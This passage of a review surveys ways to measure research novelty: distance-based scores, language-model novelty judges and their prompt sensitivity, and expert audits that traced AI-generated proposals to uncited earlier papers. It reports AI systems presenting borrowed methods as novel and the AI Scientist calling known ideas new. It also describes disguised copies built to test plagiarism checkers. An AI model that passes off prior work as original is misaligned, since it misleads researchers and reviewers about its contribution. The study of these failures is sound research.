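Replacing the whole pool with papers from a distant field is a large change. A more realistic test removes only the papers that the tested paper cites, since these include its closest declared predecessors. Relative neighbour density then rose for 79% of papers, the AI Scientist judge's score for 64% and minimum distance for 59%. When minimum distance did not rise, it nearly always stayed the same, because the nearest paper was not among those removed.

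No score reliably reflected whether a paper was compared with earlier or later work. Liu and Zhai compared each paper with the most recent papers published before it, then with an equal number published after it. A paper should look less novel against the later set, because some later papers build on it or reach the same result independently. But minimum distance fell for only 42% of papers, and its average rose slightly, from 0.252 to 0.259. The result was no better for papers that the later work was known to cite.

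The researchers suspect that the scores depend more on when papers were written than on their content. Vocabulary changes, so papers from different periods tend to be further apart, whichever came first. If they are right, an old idea restated in current terms may get a higher score than it deserves.

### Disputes from real reviews

Planted claims are artificial, so the researchers also looked for cases where a reviewer named an earlier paper as a reason to doubt a submission's novelty. They found 197 such pairs of submissions and earlier papers in reviews for ICLR 2022 and 2023. They then scored each submission with and without the named paper in the pool.

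| Score | Fell, as it should | No change | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative neighbour density | 34% | 64% | 2% |
| Minimum distance | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| NovaScore | 24% | 52% | 24% |

Even the best score responded correctly in only about a third of cases. Minimum distance can't rise when a paper joins the pool, so its zero in the last column is guaranteed. NovaScore fell and rose equally often, which suggests that its movements were noise.

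The named papers were not hard to find, since the typical one was the eighth closest to the submission by embedding distance. Liu and Zhai estimate that a score using about the 20 nearest papers would respond in more than half the cases. But an average distance can't separate the one paper that undermines the submission's originality from 19 others on the same subject, as a person could by reading them.

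### Why reviewers' ratings are a weak test

Developers often validate a novelty score by comparing it with human ratings. ICLR's ratings seem ideal for this because its reviewers rated technical and empirical novelty separately from overall quality in 2022 and 2023. Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each scale, using only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed.

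RAG-Novelty, which had failed to detect exact copies, matched the reviewers' ratings far better than any other score. Its rank correlation with them was 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty, while no other score's correlation exceeded 0.18. The researchers then replaced each paper's summary of similar work with the summary for another paper chosen at random. The correlations were practically unchanged, at 0.68 and 0.58, so RAG-Novelty was evidently rating the title and abstract without making use of the retrieved evidence.

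The ratings were closely tied to acceptance. On the technical scale, ICLR accepted 88 of the 100 papers rated most novel and rejected 99 of the 100 rated least novel. A language model that can recognise a strong abstract could therefore match the ratings without knowing anything about earlier work. The form may be partly responsible, since its fields asked about "novelty and significance" together.

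The result probably isn't due to recognising the papers from training data. In a separate test, GPT-5 mini predicted acceptance almost as well from reworded abstracts as from the originals, and it named the conference for only about 1% of papers.

Liu and Zhai also report that every correlation disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-rated group, which left little difference in ratings for any score to predict.

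Reviewers may still be able to recognise novelty. Good papers are often also new, so a sound novelty score might agree with reviewers' ratings too. But a high correlation doesn't show whether a score measures novelty or only quality. An AI research system that relied on a score that only measures quality could pursue well-presented ideas that others had already tried.

### Scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses

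Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey for *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had language models propose hypotheses about puzzles taken from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then asked the preprints' authors, who knew the earlier work particularly well, to rate up to five hypotheses each, and received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 authors.

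The researchers tested seven novelty measures, including the share of new two-word and three-word sequences, embedding distance, and how improbable the text was under a language model. Across 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, all seven identified the one that the author had rated more novel about as often as random guessing would.

A language model that the researchers trained on other authors' ratings chose correctly in 62–63% of pairs, so the ratings were not just noise. The authors knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have influenced their ratings, but this applied equally to both hypotheses in a pair.

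The result is weaker evidence against literature-based scores than it may seem, because none of the seven measures searched for earlier papers. Six compared a hypothesis with the description of the puzzle it was meant to solve, and the seventh, GraphEval, predicted a review decision. A hypothesis can be far from the puzzle's description because it is original or because it is irrelevant.

The survey also suggests that the choice of comparison matters. Authors rated a hypothesis about 0.3 points less novel on a nine-point scale for each 0.1 increase in its cosine similarity to their own. Embedding similarity did carry some information about novelty when the reference was something the author already had in mind. Bao and colleagues also tested prompted language models as judges and found that their preferences changed when the question was reworded with the same meaning.

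### Limits of the benchmark

Liu and Zhai's pools contained fewer than 2,000 papers, all on AI, so the scores may do worse when papers are compared with the whole scientific literature. The researchers could control which papers a language model retrieved but not what it had learned in training. They also had to adapt some systems. For example, they replaced the AI Scientist judge's yes-or-no verdict with its probability of answering "novel", though the two agreed 93% of the time.

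They describe their axioms as necessary but not sufficient. Minimum distance, for example, could give a string of random words a high score and still pass the copy test, because the distance would fall to zero once an identical string joined the pool. All the tests change the pool, and none checks whether the paper makes sense or its claims are true.

### New combinations of known claims

More fundamentally, combining known claims can be a contribution. The pothole paper might combine known methods of measuring vibration and making maps to give a city its first low-cost survey of its roads. If earlier papers contained each of its claims separately, NovaScore would give the paper zero. NovaScore has no equivalent of the patent examiner's test for whether a combination is obvious.

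Liu and Zhai reply that their test only requires such a paper to score lower than it would if none of its claims were known, not to score zero. They also expect the paper to be more novel if its claims were scattered over several earlier papers than if they all appeared in one. This answers the objection to the benchmark but not the objection to scores that simply count new claims.

In *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding*, Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto (2021) measure combinations directly, treating a paper as novel if the works it cites are far apart in meaning. In the version that Yin and colleagues tested, the score is the largest distance between any two references. It had a modest positive relation to authors' reports of new methods and materials in chemistry, medicine and engineering, a kind of novelty that minimum distance missed. The score would be very easy to manipulate,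 because adding one irrelevant citation to the pothole paper, such as an article on medieval poetry, could raise it.

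## Language models as judges of research novelty

A novelty judge is a language model asked to rate or rank how novel an idea or paper is. AI research systems use such judges because they can generate far more ideas than anyone has time to read. The system uses the judge's ratings to discard some ideas and refine others before it spends money on experiments. Developers also use judges to measure how novel their system's ideas are. If a judge tends to rate weak ideas highly, the system may pursue them and still get a good evaluation.

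Language models judge novelty in two formats. In pointwise judging, the model reads one idea and gives a score or verdict. In pairwise judging, it reads two and picks the more novel one. Systems combine many such verdicts through majority votes or tournaments. Pointwise judging requires the model to apply the same standard every time, while pairwise judging only requires it to notice a difference. But a pairwise judge can pick a winner even when neither idea is any good. It may also favour an idea because of its position, so careful evaluators present each pair in both orders.

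### Research questions from papers and from models

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested LLM judges on research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals because nobody has to assess a method. They started with about 200,000 computer science papers from January 2025 to April 2026 and kept highly cited ones published in journals or at conferences. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that most influenced it and the gaps in that work that it addressed. A model then used this information to reconstruct the questions behind the paper. The resulting benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 papers. People checked 50 of the questions and agreed that the source paper addressed each one.

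Six models then read the same earlier work and wrote five questions for each case. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, on how well it addressed a gap, and on non-obviousness. For non-obviousness, a 0 meant the question proposed the next experiment any reader would think of, and a 3 meant it took a striking or unexpected angle. This rating resembles the patent test of the same name, but the judges compared each question only with the background papers they were given, so a question already answered elsewhere could still score 3.

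When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the human one in 27% of cases. When they compared the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49%, mostly because there were fewer ties.

The model had an advantage in this comparison, because only the highest-scoring of its five questions counted. If a judge scored the six questions at random, without ties, a generated question would still win five times out of six, or 83% of the time. A high win rate therefore doesn't prove that a judge prefers generated questions.

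In 50 cases, two experts in the field also did a blind comparison of the human question and GPT-5.5's best one for non-obviousness, using the same scale as the judges.

| Evaluator | Preferred the human question | Preferred the generated question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

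The judges' preferences are close to their results on the full benchmark (79% and 53%), so the advantage of five attempts probably explains part of those preferences. It can't explain why the experts preferred the human questions. The experts also couldn't simply have recognised human prose, because Gemini had worded the reconstructed questions.

Expert 1's preference is clear, but Expert 2's is less certain. Expert 2 chose the human question 28 times and the generated one 19 times. An expert with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

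### Distance and narrowness

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers, but Sinhahajari and colleagues found that the human questions were closer to those papers in embedding space. In cases with one background paper, the human questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to its contributions, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5.5's questions. A second embedding model gave 0.61 and 0.59. The human questions were closer on average than those of all six models, whichever embedding model the researchers used.

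A distance-based novelty score would therefore have ranked the generated questions higher, contrary to the experts' judgment. This may be partly because the researchers reconstructed the human questions from gaps in the same background papers, so those questions and the papers probably share vocabulary. A narrow question can also introduce many details that the paper never mentions, which increases its distance from the paper without making it more important.

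*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives another reason not to reward distance from human work. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blinded expert review, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. The study concludes that these ideas were probably weaker directions rather than opportunities people had missed.

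Sinhahajari and colleagues then had the two judges rate narrowness directly. On the main scale, source-boundedness, a question scores 0 if it addresses a broader problem or new direction and 3 if it directly tests or modifies the source paper's contribution. For example, the instructions classify "Can GRPO be extended with uncertainty-aware advantage normalization?" as source-bound because it proposes changing one existing training method, GRPO.

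When asked about this explicitly, the same judges rated the human questions as less source-bound than GPT-5.5's in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. A judge can evidently detect narrowness when asked about it, but doesn't count it against a question when rating novelty.

The researchers also argue that the experts' views of non-obviousness correlate strongly with narrowness. The narrowness ratings matched Expert 1's choice of question in 72% and 76% of cases, but Expert 2's in only 46% and 50%. Always picking the human question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%. The ratings are therefore consistent with the experts' general preference for human questions but don't help predict which questions they preferred.

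In another test, the researchers removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt that Gemini used to write questions. The experts found the new questions broader, and the average source-boundedness of the broadest question in each set of five fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the human questions. However, Gemini gave the new questions lower novelty scores when it judged them. Its average score for the best question fell from 2.39 to 1.90 on originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 on non-obviousness. A system that selected questions by these scores would tend to favour narrow ones again.

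In 50 new cases, the experts still preferred the human questions, by 62% to 24% and 56% to 36%. They may object to more than narrowness, though the judges rated most of the generated questions in this sample as more source-bound than the human ones.

### The effect of a changed prompt

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the judge's setup. They took ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and used a language model to search the reviews for passages that affirmed or disputed a paper's novelty. A human annotator agreed with the model's classification in 47 of 50 cases.

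The researchers labelled a paper novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones, each written as an abstract without experimental results. For a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 154 ideas, given only a research area and without access to the literature. The researchers assumed these were less novel than the 154 that reviewers had praised.

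Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic served as judges. Each run changed one design choice and kept the rest of the procedure the same. In the pairwise format, a judge normally compared each pair six times, three times in each order, and the winner was the idea it chose more often.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the human idea over the generated one, with ties counted as wrong. The standard prompt defines novelty and warns against crediting trivial combinations. The other three prompts are much shorter. Two of them mention conference reviewers who supposedly judged one idea novel and the other not, or one more novel than the other. The third just has the judge pick the novel idea.

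| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewers: one novel, one not | Reviewers: one more novel | "Which is novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 92% | 60% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 79% | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 94% | 60% | 41% |

Removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, from 93.5% to 40.9%. A drop that large requires the model to change its verdict on at least 52.6% of the pairs, and it did so on 55.8%. Whether or not the labels are right, one of two opposite verdicts on the same pair must be wrong.

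The prompts set slightly different tasks, since predicting what reviewers thought is different from judging novelty. Telling the judges that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not may have helped them recognise which idea came from a successful paper. Compared with the standard prompt, this wording raised accuracy for all six judges when a model had generated one of the ideas, but changed it little when people had written both. The other prompt that mentions reviewers lowered accuracy for all six when one idea was generated. Writing style doesn't explain the whole effect, because after the researchers rewrote every idea as a short research plan, GPT-5.4 still scored 90% with the mention of reviewers and 22% without it.

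A developer also could not find the best prompt by testing it on human papers, because changes to the prompt had different effects when one of the ideas was generated. When both ideas came from people, removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. When one idea was generated, GPT-5.4 became the less stable of the two. The warning against trivial combinations also mattered more in these mixed comparisons, and every judge did worse at them without it.

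The choice of prompt can also affect which research system looks better. The researchers had the judges compare ideas by Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet as judge, Opus won 38% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 67% when the prompt said that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Ties counted against Opus, so Sonnet didn't necessarily win the other pairs. With each of the OpenAI judges, Opus's win rate varied by only 3 to 5 points across prompts.

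### Retrieval and longer reasoning

A judge can't recognise an old idea it has never come across, so looking up earlier work might help. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five relevant abstracts with each idea, pairwise accuracy improved by at most 16 points, and only for some models. More reasoning helped even less. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and sometimes improved it.

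To see how retrieval could cause errors, the researchers examined ten cases in which it had changed GPT-5.4's verdict from correct to wrong. In one case, a paper combined two known methods of comparing probability distributions, and a reviewer had praised the combination. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 recognised that the methods were old but judged the combination new. With retrieved papers on each method, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients" and rejected it.

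The opposite also happened. A generated proposal called ChemoSense would learn to represent tastes and smells by relating them to images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first judged it not novel, describing it as a broad mixture of known components. After reading the abstracts of five retrieved papers, none of which covered the whole proposal, it judged the idea novel. The prompt probably encouraged this mistake by defining novelty in relation to the supplied papers, which in effect limited the comparison to those five abstracts and left out what the model had learned in training.

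Even with unlimited web searches, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged novelty less accurately than Claude Opus 4.6 did with the five abstracts. Judging ideas one at a time, it had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the "novel" and "not novel" verdicts) of 0.78. That was 11 points lower than Opus, at ten times the cost.

Specialised checkers did even worse. The AI Scientist's novelty judge, run on the human ideas with Opus 4.6, cost $77.91 and scored a macro-F1 of 0.65. A plain prompt to the same model, with low reasoning effort, cost $2.43 and scored 0.74. The literature-based checker by Shahid and colleagues scored 0.56.

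*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) found that, across ten models and six disciplines, judges with structured search tools generally did better than those with ordinary web search or none. But the benchmark scores papers with an index based partly on bibliographic data, and the tools also supply bibliographic data. They may therefore give the judge some of the information behind the correct answer, whereas a newly generated idea has no such data for them to supply.

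### The assumption about generated ideas

The accuracy figures for generated ideas depend on the assumption that each is less novel than the human idea in its pair. This is plausible because the human ideas came from the conference's top papers and the generated ones came from a single request to an older model. The assumption is less plausible for ideas from newer models or full research systems.

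To check the doubtful cases, Sternlicht and colleagues had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs of ideas, each with one human and one generated idea, without knowing where the ideas came from. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to pick the human idea in 25 of the pairs, and the other five were controls. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel. The professor called one of them, a method for finding cause and effect between video, sound and text, "a generic shallow combination" of old techniques.

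If one in ten labels for such pairs were wrong, a perfect run of 30 would occur only about 4% of the time. So most of the errors were probably the judge's. But this was the opinion of one professor, who may sometimes have recognised machine-written text.

A judge can also match the labels without assessing novelty. Any judge that could recognise generated text would get a perfect score on these pairs, so the 100% for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that it is a perfect judge of novelty. The pairs in which people wrote both ideas contrast highly rated papers with rejected ones, so a judge can do well on them by recognising general quality, as RAG-Novelty did with earlier ICLR ratings. Liu and Zhai's tests, which change the reference pool, don't need such labels, and neither does the finding that judges change their verdicts.

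### Reasons that don't match the score

A language model's explanation can sound convincing even when its score is wrong. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark built from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) that combines the reviewers' ratings, and the benchmark includes only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. A model reads an idea and about 25 abstracts of related work, then gives a score and its reasons.

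GPT-5 did best of the seven models, with a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the five scores) of 17.2%. Guessing at random would give about 18.5% on the same 277 test ideas. None of the models gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that deserved it, and most of their scores were 3s and 4s. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, more than the 0.86 points from always answering 3.

The reasons looked much better. By the benchmark's measure, GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. They contained few unsupported statements. Some of this coverage may come from length, since the models often added about as many points of their own as the reviewers had made. The measure is also generous because it can count several versions of one point as covering several different points. A model could also give almost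 any score alongside a long list of old and new features.

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same preference for middle scores in newer models, the best of which reached 17.1%. They suspected that the models had formed a better judgement than the one they reported, and tried to extract it in three steps:

1. The model reasons about the idea using descriptions of the five levels, without numbers.
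2. When it finishes reasoning, a small classifier reads its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its processing at that moment, and predicts the level. The classifier has learned from 1,104 ideas with human scores.
3. The program inserts the predicted level, and the model writes an explanation to go with it.

A classifier using the models' hidden states beat the best competing method by an average of 22.3% in relative terms across nine open models, with macro-F1 scores from 20.0% to 25.2%. It also correctly classified some of the ideas at both ends of the novelty scale. So the hidden states contain some useful information that the models' own scores leave out.

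Even so, the best result is only about 7 points above random guessing, which doesn't show that the models can judge how novel an idea is. When Schopf and colleagues applied the classifier at the first word or word fragment of the reasoning, it averaged 20.0%, compared with 22.3% at the end and about 18.5% for random guessing. So about 1.5 of the 3.8 points gained over guessing were there before the model had written out any comparison with earlier work. In the third step, the model writes its explanation after it receives the verdict, so a fluent explanation is no evidence that the verdict is right.

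### Experts disagree too

One could reply that novelty is partly subjective and that a model shouldn't have to match experts who disagree with each other. The two experts in the RQ-Bench comparison gave the same verdict in only 60% of cases. Even that overstates their agreement, because both usually preferred the human question. If their choices in individual cases had been unrelated, they would still have agreed this often:

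0.78 × 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.38 + 0.08 × 0.06 ≈ 0.49, or 49%

The experts therefore agreed only about 11 percentage points more often than expected by chance. Expert 1 and Gemini agreed in 22% of cases, compared with 19% expected by chance. The low agreement between Expert 1 and Gemini comes almost entirely from their opposite overall preferences, not from a tendency to reverse each other's verdicts on particular questions.

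The reply is therefore right about individual cases, because one expert's verdict can't reliably show that a judge was wrong about a particular question. The reply is less convincing about the overall pattern, since both experts leaned towards the human questions and both judges leaned the other way, although Expert 2's preference could be due to chance. It also doesn't excuse a judge that gives opposite answers about the same two ideas when the prompt changes. People might also be sensitive to wording, but neither study tested that.

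Experts can agree more often if they discuss their reasons. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Discussion, together with a filter that kept only confident judgements, raised the estimated agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%.

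Baig and colleagues then limited the benchmark mainly to clear cases, in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, with estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. The test covers overall research judgement, not just novelty, so a model could fail for other reasons, such as misjudging whether an experiment is practical.

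Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on TASTE. The test has only 92 pairs, which gives each model's result a margin of error of about 10 points, too wide to rank the models reliably.

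## Tracing AI-generated research to earlier work

The experts who checked those language-model judges mostly compared ideas with one another. An expert can also take a single idea and search for the earlier work it came from. This takes longer, and it can lead to a very different conclusion about how original AI-generated research is.

### Blind ratings of AI and human ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from researchers and a language model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 natural language processing researchers $300 each to write a project proposal on a topic such as factual accuracy or computer code. For each proposal, a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another on the same topic. A model then edited all the proposals into one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them.

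The AI proposals averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. Both averages were below 6, the score on the review form for an idea that probably differed enough from existing work for a new paper. A 5 was for an idea that differed, but not enough.

The AI had an advantage in selection. The system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates to leave about 200, and ran a tournament to choose the best. Each person submitted one idea, and 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) therefore describes the result as a comparison of two ways of generating and selecting ideas.

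The form encouraged reviewers to search for related work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to papers to show that a proposal was not new. But a review took 32 minutes on average and also covered feasibility, likely effectiveness and excitement. A low novelty score with a link to the earlier paper is good evidence that an idea is old. A high score shows only that the reviewer didn't know of a match or find one in that time. It is also little evidence of whether the idea works. When researchers carried out such ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the human ideas scored higher than the AI ones on many measures.

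### Experts told to look for a source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that a document was copied and try to find the original. All 50 documents were AI-generated: 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system, the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published in full, and ten papers that the developers of the AI Scientist had showcased. Twelve experts selected the 36 new proposals, each choosing three from five on a topic they knew well.

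The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. For each document with a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

| Score | Meaning | Final number of documents | Number with a reply from source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method maps one-to-one onto one or two earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 5 |
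| 3 | The method resembles existing ones but has no exact match | 16 (32%) | 4 |
| 2 | The resemblance is very slight | 14 (28%) | 2 |
| 1 | The document is completely novel | 2 (4%) | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. Source authors confirmed such a score for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The share rises to 36% when it includes six more documents whose source authors the researchers couldn't reach. Another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work.

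The experts were harsher at first, flagging 24 documents, almost half, with a score of 4 or 5. Source authors lowered the scores of six of the 18 documents in the last column to below 4, and the other six flagged cases went unanswered. If source authors had confirmed the unanswered cases at the same rate, two in three, the final figure would have been 32%.

Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples, which developers had presented as samples of what their systems could do. The other seven were among the 36 new proposals (19%).

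### One proposal and its source

One of Si and colleagues' published AI proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is a method for estimating how uncertain a language model is about an answer. An expert traced it to Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, and gave it a 5, which the authors of that paper confirmed. The steps match as follows:

| Step | AI proposal | Earlier paper |
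|---|---|---|
| Collect answers | Generate five "solution attempts" with varied prompts | Sample several responses to the same question |
| Compare them | Ask the model whether each pair is consistent and mutually supportive | Score each pair's similarity, for example with a small model that detects whether one implies the other |
| Build a graph | Link the attempts in a "resonance graph" | Link the responses in a graph, written as a "weighted adjacency matrix" |
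| Score the graph | Compute a "resonance score" from its connectivity and centrality | Compute an uncertainty score from its eigenvalues |
| Calibrate | Convert the score into a calibrated uncertainty estimate | Report calibrated confidence measures as an extra analysis |

The eigenvalues in the earlier paper are numbers, λ, that describe how a graph divides into clusters. The score is

uncertainty = sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues

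The uncertainty measure roughly counts the different meanings among the answers. Suppose a model answers a question about Zeus's city with "Olympia", a longer sentence naming Olympia, and "Corinth". If the first two count as identical and the third as unrelated, the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 1, and the uncertainty is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Three identical answers would give 1, the minimum. In the AI proposal's example, three solutions all find that a train travels 150 miles, and the proposal also assigns them a very low uncertainty.

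The proposal differs from the earlier work in that it varies the prompts, uses the language model itself to compare answers, and suggests scoring the graph with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. Someone could test whether these changes help, so "direct copy", the rubric's name for a 5, describes the sequence of steps better than it describes all the components.

Three blind reviewers for Si and colleagues had each given this proposal a 6 for novelty. All three noticed that it resembled methods that check whether a model's answers agree. One searched for an exact match, found none, and said the graph was the part they had not seen before. Lin and colleagues had posted their graph method online more than a year earlier.

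In a second case, an AI Scientist paper called "DualDiff" proposed combining the outputs of two networks with learned weights. The expert found the same weighting mechanism in an earlier paper on image generation, along with a close equivalent of DualDiff's "diversity loss" under the name "diffusion prior loss". The researchers who wrote the earlier paper agreed with the expert. The AI Scientist runs up to 20 rounds of searches for papers to cite, but it did not find this one.

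### Why automatic detectors missed the matches

In Si and colleagues' system, a language model checked each proposal for originality by searching Semantic Scholar for the ten most similar papers and comparing the proposal with each one. This removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also tried two outside tools on the 12 confirmed documents. Turnitin identified none of the sources. OpenScholar, a search system that covers 45 million papers, suggested four or five related papers per document but included the source for only one document.

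For a larger test, they had GPT-4o write disguised proposals based on 480 papers, one paper each, with instructions to change the terminology and avoid overlapping text. They then measured how often each method detected the copying:

| What the detector could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
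| The proposal and the model's memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The researchers tried Turnitin and OpenScholar on 36 proposals, and neither tool detected any of them. GPT-4o did better from memory, possibly because it had written the proposals.

The models usually recognised a copy when they had the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. If they judged retrieved papers equally well, Claude's searches found the source about 58% of the time (51.3/88.8) and GPT-4o's about 77%. The disguise removed the wording that Turnitin could have matched, and a search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to find a paper about a weighted adjacency matrix. One copy was detected because its numbers matched the source's. Both texts proposed to extend a model's context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in one day on a single 80-gigabyte processor, using 85% less computing resources.

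Every proposal in this test was a copy, so a detector that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how often the models would label an original proposal as plagiarised.

Newer search methods do better. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find the sources of 200 machine-generated papers in a collection of 100,000 articles. Each generated paper was merged from two to four real ones. On average, the best team's first ten results contained 85% of a paper's sources. That team searched for each sentence separately, using both words and embeddings, and single sentences worked better than longer passages. The task was easier than a real search because the sources were always in the collection and the organisers had favoured papers with recoverable traces of their sources.

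Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, also tested for false alarms. They disguised 95 recent papers in four ways each and put the original among up to 19 related papers. Their checker, ClaimNov, which compares individual claims, rejected 367 of the 380 disguised proposals and named the right source for 366. It rejected only 1.5% of 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from earlier work but that researchers later published in part. The existing checks that caught the most copies also tended to reject the most of these new ideas. ClaimNov had at most 20 papers to consider for each disguised proposal, so its ability to recognise a source in this test doesn't show that it can find one among millions.

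### When the AI Scientist checks itself

A novelty check can also fail when nobody has disguised anything. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. They had to supply two example ideas. The system generated ten more and labelled all 12 as novel.

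At least four of the ideas were already known, including both of the researchers' examples. One was e-fold cross-validation, a way of estimating a model's accuracy with less computation. Papers using exactly that name were available on Semantic Scholar, but the system still labelled the idea novel and wrote a paper about it without citing them. Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keyword matching. The 12 out of 12 result is not a general error rate, because they tested one topic with a 2024 model and the system had sometimes rejected an idea in earlier trials.

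### No human papers for comparison

The most serious weakness of Gupta and Pruthi's study is that no expert searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way. Si and colleagues had published four human proposals alongside the four AI ones, so a small comparison was possible.

After peer reviewers objected, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to search old reviews of 990 papers from four conferences for complaints of copying. Reviewers had made complaints equivalent to a score of 4 or 5 about roughly 3% of the papers, with a range of 0.8% to 6.3% across conferences. However, nobody had told those reviewers to presume copying, and the blind reviewers of the "Semantic Resonance" proposal didn't accuse it of copying. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of the instructions.

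A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a thorough search lowered the novelty score of 24% of Si and colleagues' AI ideas to 1 and left the rest at the average:

0.76 × 5.64 + 0.24 × 1 ≈ 4.5

That is below the human average of 4.84. But nobody knows what share of the human ideas the same search would trace, and if it were more than about 8%, the AI ideas would be ahead again.

The instructions may also have encouraged experts to see copies where there were none, since they stated the study's hypothesis and told experts to focus on strong cases. Gupta and Pruthi compare this to looking for bugs in software, where someone who expects bugs finds more and can then confirm each one. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people can disagree about whether two methods are the same. Source authors lowered 10 of the 18 scores they checked, four of them by at least two points.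 That corrected some excessive accusations, but nobody rechecked the low scores, so the study could also have missed copies, which is why Gupta and Pruthi consider 24% a lower bound.

The rate is also uncertain because the experts may have picked the proposals that looked easiest to trace. If the 24 they left out contained no copies, 7 of the 60 new proposals, or 12%, would be copies. Even without this problem, 12 cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%.

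All the documents also came from 2024 systems, so the percentage may not apply to current models. No one appears to have repeated the study with newer models and matched human papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall distribution of ideas in the two groups but doesn't trace them to sources. A blind replication would have to hide which documents came from a model, but Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple program could tell the two kinds apart with 94% accuracy from the words in their titles alone.

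### Borrowing and independent rediscovery

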